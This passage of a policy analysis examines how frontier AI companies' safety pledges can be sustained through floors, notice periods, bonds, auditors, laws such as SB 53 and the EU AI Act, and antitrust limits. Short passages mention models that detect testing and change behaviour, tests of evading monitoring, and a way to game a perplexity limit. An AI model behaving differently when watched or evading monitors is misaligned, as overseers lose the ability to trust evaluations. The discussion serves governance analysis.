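This can help even in the prisoner's dilemma (Game 1), where a lone defector gets 4, companies that all hold back get 3 each and companies that all race get 1 each. If rivals respond after a fraction f of the period, the defector averages 4f + (1 − f) = 1 + 3f, which is less than 3 when f is below two thirds. So if companies notice exits reasonably quickly, a floor can sustain a pledge that trust alone couldn't.

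The right floor is hard to choose. With a floor of 70, the pledge would end if a government forced A out, because D has already left. With a floor of 40, C could leave and race while B, E and F still had to hold back. Whatever the floor, the pledge does not restrain companies that never signed it.

Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' safeguards if they are all careful, which resembles a conditional pledge. But Anthropic doesn't specify which companies it means, and it decides whether the condition is met. A rival therefore can't know whether its own caution would trigger the promise.

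### Responding by degrees

When one company exits, the others could suspend only the promise it has broken, and only for a fixed time, which is less drastic than releasing everyone from the pledge. A temporary suspension is most useful when companies might misread one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody mistakes a harmless rewording for a breach. If the companies respond by abandoning the pledge for good, it has only a 54% chance of lasting a year. If they suspend it for a month and then resume, it is in force about 95% of the time.

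But forgiveness weakens deterrence. In the repeated version of Game 1, a company that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in the next if its rival retaliates for one round. That deters only a company that values the next round more than half as much as the current one. If retaliation lasts forever, the threshold falls to one third.

Graded responses can also erode a pledge. If each company answers a rival's cut in safety testing with a cut half as large, a reduction of 40 hours leads to reductions of 20, 10 and 5, and the cuts shrink toward zero. But if each company cuts slightly more than its rival to stay ahead, the testing eventually disappears. Loosening the pledge for everyone may not keep members in for long either, as the banks' climate alliance showed.

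### Notice periods and published reasons

A notice period delays an exit, which gives the pressure behind it time to pass. The Paris Agreement barred countries from giving notice for three years, and leaving took another year after that. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit didn't take effect until November 2020, and his successor rejoined the following February. No other country followed. The notice period preserved only the country's membership, though, because Trump stopped implementing the agreement on the day of his announcement.

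In the six-company example, suppose A must give six months' notice. If a court lifts the government's threat in that time, A can cancel its exit before E, F and C respond. A court might well act that fast, as the California judge did within a month in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But E might react to A's notice without waiting for A to leave, and then the cascade would start earlier. A notice period also helps little when the threat lasts, as it did for the American banks.

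When a company publishes its reasons for leaving a pledge, it helps prevent an information cascade, in which rivals copy the exit because they assume the company knows something they don't. Rivals can instead judge its evidence directly. But the company chooses which reasons to publish, and if it left for money, it may claim that it left on principle.

Anthropic publishes a change log with its safety policy but gives no advance notice of changes, since it may release a new version on the day it takes effect. The company is open about some retreats in the log. In the March 2025 entry, it acknowledges dropping a commitment to have the tests for the next safety level defined by the time it developed models at the current one. The entry for February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere.

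### Money and control

A company could also deposit a bond that it forfeits if it breaks the pledge. In Game 1, dropping the pledge raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever the rival does, so a bond worth more than 1 makes keeping the pledge the better choice. Builders and mining companies routinely post bonds, but no frontier developer appears to have posted one for its safety framework. The bond might have to be enormous. If leading the industry were worth $500 billion and a pause reduced a company's chance of leading by two percentage points, the bond would have to exceed $10 billion. An independent party would also have to decide whether the company had forfeited it.

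Companies could instead make winning less valuable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise in advance to share much of any enormous profit from AI with society. In Gan's model of three racing labs, described earlier, the pressure to race depends on the prize's share of everything at stake. If that share fell from a half to a third, the labs would still race, but they would demand 23 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as a common rule would, down from 33 times.

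Control rights change who decides whether to keep a pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose, although only shareholders can sue them for failing to. It also set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. A trustee with nothing to gain from speed should have a higher threshold for abandoning a pledge than an investor. But the safety policy requires Anthropic's board only to consult the trust before changing the rules, so the trustees can block a retreat only through the votes of the directors they elected.

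OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that nonprofit control protects OpenAI's mission. The letter points out that the articles of incorporation require OpenAI to put benefiting humanity ahead of any wish to build artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already learned how hard such control is to use. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without the people who wanted him back. Directors who ordered a long pause could face the same kind of revolt, although this dispute wasn't about a safety pledge.

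### Reports from staff

Secret breaches can set off a cascade when they come to light, but an internal reporting channel gives a company a chance to correct them first. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously to the officer responsible for the policy or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate.

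If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public, so rivals might never hear about it. Staff also need to see evidence of a breach before they can report it. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read the company's unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 people must receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. Vague promises also make breaches hard to prove, since an employee can hardly show that the company failed to "strongly consider" a pause.

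### A model of pledges with penalties

Han and colleagues modeled a voluntary pledge with a penalty for breaking it. Two companies race for a large prize and choose whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money, and a company that skips them works s times as fast. But if a company that skips them wins, it has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

The prize is so large that the other payoffs barely matter. Two careful companies share it. Two reckless ones also share it but finish s times as fast, so recklessness is better for both if s(1 − p) is more than 1. A reckless company facing a careful one takes the whole prize. Adding up both kinds of opponent, a reckless company gets one and a half prizes, multiplied by s(1 − p), and a careful one gets half a prize. Recklessness therefore spreads as long as 3s(1 − p) is more than 1. At s = 1.5, this produces three zones:

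| Chance of disaster | Better for both companies | What spreads without a pledge | What spreads with a pledge and effective penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Speed, by companies that openly decline to sign |
| 33–78% | Safety | Speed | Safety, at first mostly by companies that sign and punish cheats |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Safety, mostly without signing |

The pledge takes effect only if both companies sign. If a signatory skips the precautions, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A company that never signed can race without punishment. The model has 100 companies that tend to copy whichever strategies do best and occasionally try a new one at random.

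Voluntary signing mainly avoids punishing speed in the first zone, where speed does more good than harm. When penalties apply to every reckless company, signed or not, cheap and effective penalties suppress this useful risk-taking. In the middle zone, signing helps because careful companies can tell in advance which rivals refuse to sign, and can race against them to avoid being exploited.

Penalties have to be strong to keep out companies that sign the pledge and then ignore its precautions. In one version of the model, punishment cuts such a company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and the company punishing it loses 0.3. If the punisher loses as much speed as the company it punishes, some of the companies that ignore the precautions survive. The White House and Seoul commitments have no penalties, so the model gives little reason to expect them to keep such companies out.

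The result assumes that companies can see who cheated and that a disaster ruins only the reckless company. These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. An AI catastrophe, for example, might ruin careful rivals too. It is also unclear how one developer could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, but that would hurt some companies much more than others. They left pledges among more than two companies to future work. Their earlier research found that the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears when more companies are in the race.

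### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

Penalties work only if companies can agree on what counts as a breach. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a metric they might share. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for judging models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

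Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help its competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI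 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability:

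| OpenAI model | Approximate loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had given a similar warning about laws that assume capability comes from ever larger initial training runs.

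There are other ways to get around a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so the heights of the published loss curves can't be compared, although Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test.

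Their concern about unused progress matters more for cascades. Under a limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them. The longer the limit lasted, the further ahead a defector could jump by breaking it. In the six-company example, every company's threshold would fall a little each month even if nobody left. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though they would prefer to restrict research on training methods too.

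Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with a score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would put outside auditors inside companies to check the numbers. These measures track the danger more directly but are harder to define and measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to measure the share of research that AI performs. But Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

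Perplexity may be most useful as one trigger among several. A company can measure it early, before spending months on reinforcement learning, and a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability, though a high loss can't show that a model is safe.

### Rigid pledges and false reports

If a pledge forces a company to stop work when a model crosses a threshold, its leaders have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky described feeling this pressure at Anthropic. If the company can easily revise the pledge, though, its leaders can report the truth and then change the rule. A safety pledge therefore seems likely either to encourage dishonest assessments or to place no real constraint on the company.

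Anthropic's record suggests that a company reports danger more honestly when the consequences for it are smaller. Anthropic activated its manageable ASL-3 safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous, but abandoned its promise to pause when the next thresholds might have required stopping for years. Companies would therefore probably report more honestly under a pledge with several modest steps than under one with a single drastic consequence. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with "less demanding versions of the mitigations". But if the danger keeps growing, the company eventually reaches a step that is too demanding for it to accept, and is again tempted to report dishonestly.

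A pledge can also be made easier to tighten than to loosen. A company might apply stricter rules at once but delay weaker ones for six months and keep any model already in training under the old rules. This would have stopped xAI from removing the thresholds that Grok 4 had just exceeded, if xAI's draft framework had been in force. It would do less against a company that plans ahead. Karnofsky had pushed for Anthropic's rewrite for about a year, so six months' notice would have given critics time to object but probably wouldn't have changed the result.

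Taking the judgement away from the people who stand to lose from it deals with the motive for false reports more directly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The trust or an outside auditor could decide instead, but might still be unsure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement.

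A board that adopts any of these rules can usually repeal them by the same vote, including the rule that requires notice. To prevent that, a company could put the rules in a contract with its rivals or in a charter that only shareholders can amend. But this would also make honest mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

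## Enforcement from outside: law, auditors and courts

A company's board can repeal its own safety policy but not a statute. A law can also bind companies that would never have signed a pledge.

In Game 1, a fine of more than 1 for dropping the pledge cancels the gain from doing so, just as a large enough bond would. It also removes the fear of being left behind, because the rival faces the same fine. A fine of 0.5 would achieve nothing in Game 1. In Game 2, a company keeps the pledge only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will, and a fine of 0.5 would lower that threshold to 25%.

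This assumes that the authorities catch and fine every cheat. If they catch only one in four, the fine has to be 4 to have the same effect as a guaranteed fine of 1. A regulator therefore needs large fines or good inspectors, and neither helps if the rule demands very little.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each turned parts of the voluntary system into law.

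| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| **Who decides how much risk is too much** | The company | The company | The company, for risks that include four named in the code |
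| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but lets the company decide what to do about each. A company could promise only to review its test results and consider appropriate steps. If it makes a specific promise, it breaks the law by ignoring that promise or lying about complying with it. But it can still loosen the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so rewriting a promise remains almost as easy as before.

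New York took the same approach. The legislature's original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December 2025.

The EU rules specify more of what developers must do. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that such requirements raise the minimum standard for all developers at once. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory chooses its own level of acceptable risk but must not proceed with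 a model that exceeds it. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul, but without a regulator to enforce it. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still meet the act's requirements another way.

The penalties differ greatly. Gallagher reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is therefore trivial for such a company, although a public finding that it broke the law might drive away customers and staff. At the same revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. That is still far below the $10 billion bond in the previous section's example, but the EU can also restrict a model's access to its market, which might hurt more than a fine.

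### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and already had a detailed safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no legal force. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. This document was legally binding, but Gallagher calls it significantly thinner because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. It therefore left Anthropic a lot of discretion.

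Anthropic said the documents had different purposes. The new one would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the voluntary policy would describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. This makes some sense, because if a state could fine a company over every sentence of its policy, the company's lawyers would want to delete the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about the company's aims.

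The episode suggests that a company may promise less when somebody can enforce the promise, even if the company supports the law. But enforceability can't be the only reason promises get weaker, because two months later Anthropic also dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 did not enforce. Putting that promise in the compliance document might not have saved it either, since Anthropic could have removed it by publishing its reasons, and it published them anyway.

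One remedy is to have someone other than the company write the minimum standard. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of meeting them. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength. He may be right about technical details, but a legislature could require every framework to specify a safeguard for each level of danger without choosing the safeguards.

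### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked for much stronger rules than SB 53. He argued that even if most developers were careful, the defection of one could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants legislation to include:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
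2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models, and the government could block the release, internal use or training of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
4. Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

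For the last of these, Amodei had suggested in September either limiting the computing power companies use for capability research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that this method, combined with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from liability.

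Anthropic had published a more detailed plan in June. The Decoder reports that the plan would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient reviewer. Anthropic (2026) said it was more confident about some parts of the plan than others.

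*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them regulatory capture, arguing that small companies couldn't afford to comply. He had already argued in September that developers were responsible for making their own technology safe. He suggested that fears of AI were overblown and "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

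Whether small companies would bear the costs depends on whom the law covers. SB 53 requires frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could have a similar exemption. Such an exemption has a drawback, though, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism, that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. A rule that froze the companies' ranking would suit Anthropic, but the rules Amodei proposes wouldn't necessarily do that, because the leader would normally reach a capability threshold first and its rivals could catch up while it waited. Anthropic could gain more from the details, such as where the thresholds lie or which testers get a licence, so it makes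 sense to take its proposals seriously without letting it write the law.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with the Democrats.

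### What an auditor can establish

An auditor makes cheating easier to detect, so a smaller penalty can deter it. In Game 1, if an auditor raised the chance of catching a cheat from 25% to 80%, the fine needed to deter cheating would fall from just over 4 to just over 1.25. Rivals would also have less reason to fear secret breaches, provided they heard the auditor's findings.

Checking whether a company followed a procedure is much easier than checking whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer reports a low risk that its model will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. An auditor might agree only because the model isn't capable enough to do such harm, while having little confidence in the developer's safeguards or training.

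A model that is safe only because it is weak may have a dangerous successor. An audit that assessed only whether the model's risk was low would pass it and miss this danger.

An auditor with access to confidential evidence can also correct the impression a company gives, even when the details must stay secret. If the published examples make the company's monitoring look better than the unpublished ones do, the auditor can say so. But the auditor can't be sure it has seen everything relevant, and a company that invites an auditor can usually choose not to invite it back.

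Some models can also detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to such a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer can find signs of misalignment, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's theory that accountability requires an outsider who can see what an organisation does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough. Rost finds that America's Food and Drug Administration meets all three requirements when it regulates medical devices, because it reviews them before sale, holds public hearings and can withdraw its approval. METR's review partly met the first two requirements, but METR had no power to stop Anthropic from training its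 next model.

An auditor is also only as useful as the standard it applies. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its own compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

### Whether a broken pledge is deception

A company that breaks a safety pledge might face a lawsuit under consumer law, even if no law requires the pledge. California's Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Courts can order a company to stop such a practice and give money back, but can't award damages. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. A nonprofit campaigning on AI safety might find that hard to show, although in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice. California courts also sometimes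 decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, which could block a suit to stop the whole industry from developing more advanced models.

Such a plaintiff might also quote company leaders' warnings about AI. If those warnings could help plaintiffs win, executives would have a reason to stop giving them. A lawsuit meant to make companies act on their leaders' fears could then lead those leaders to understate their fears, which is what Kuran called knowledge falsification.

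A narrower case could concern one broken promise. The lawsuit over Nike's defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories is a useful precedent. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that Nike's factual claims about its own operations could count as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection under the First Amendment. Nike settled the following year, before any court had decided whether the claims were false.

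A safety pledge is harder to challenge because much of it concerns the future. A company hasn't lied if it meant its promise to pause and later changed its mind. To show fraud, a plaintiff would need evidence that the company never intended to keep the promise, such as internal documents obtained through a court order.

A company takes a bigger legal risk by leaving a promise on its website after it stops following it than by openly changing the promise, because customers may rely on a false description of what the company does now. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy policies as deceptive for this reason. By this standard, xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge than Anthropic's open rewrite of its promise to pause. xAI could still argue that the limit didn't cover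 coding models, and a plaintiff would have to show that the difference between the published limit and the company's conduct misled people. Deception law therefore favours companies that announce when they weaken or drop a promise, and those that promised little to begin with.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Companies can also face lawsuits for agreeing to be cautious. On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

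This follows the main distinction in American antitrust law, between companies that agree to act together and companies that act alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans only agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiffs have to prove that the chief executives' statements on 12 September amounted to an agreement and weren't just public replies to an essay. They may also struggle to show harm, since little visible slowdown followed.

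A real joint pause would be legally riskier. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a safety test would notify its rivals, and all of them would stop similar work until they had adequate safeguards. This might be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust violation. Sharing test methods or accident reports carries much less legal risk. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the actual damages, so a company may avoid even cooperation that it could probably defend.

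Conditional pledges have the same problem, because a promise that depends on rivals' promises looks more like an agreement with them. A company that pauses alone faces less legal risk but is more likely to lose business to its rivals.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a pause by saying that competition made them reckless would be making a similar argument.

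Felstead describes several ways to reduce the risk:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the law on joint research ventures | Courts would judge safety pauses by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses | Congress would have to define a genuine safety reason |
| Copy the 2015 exemption for sharing cybersecurity threats | Companies could exchange information about dangerous models | It would cover information but not a pause |
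| Issue new guidelines from the Justice Department and FTC | Companies would know which kinds of cooperation the agencies accept | The agencies can withdraw them, as they did with the old ones in December 2024 |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan | Companies would learn its view before they acted | They would need a new review for each plan |

The last two would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

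In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass a narrow exemption that year. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, which gave Felstead some hope of new ones. He has since questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

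People outside the administration also oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

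A law requiring every developer to pause would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe.

### Hostile governments and foreign rivals

Outside enforcement depends on a government that wants to enforce the rules. In the earlier cases, Republican officials used antitrust law to threaten banks in a climate alliance, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. A federal agency that could block training runs would give a hostile administration another way to punish a company. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law firms' victories suggest that courts can enforce such safeguards,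 but a developer could lose its lead while waiting months for a ruling.

The danger is smaller when several governments have separate rules. A change of president can quickly make a voluntary pledge unfashionable, but it doesn't repeal California's law or the EU's. Congress could still override state laws. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress do so without imposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress agreed, the companies' promises would again be largely voluntary in the United States.

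Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. The EU's rules cover foreign developers that sell models in Europe, but not a Chinese company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in China. Amodei proposes protecting the American lead while developers slow down. He would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He also wants developers to guard their model weights and research secrets, and he wants a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs.

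These measures might slow Chinese developers but wouldn't make them careful, so Chinese competition would still limit how long a domestic slowdown can last. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and a legal waiting period delays each new generation of models by three months. If Chinese developers kept their previous pace, the lead would disappear after three generations. It would last longer if the export controls worked, or if American companies could keep making progress with their older models while they waited, but in the second case the law would also slow them less.
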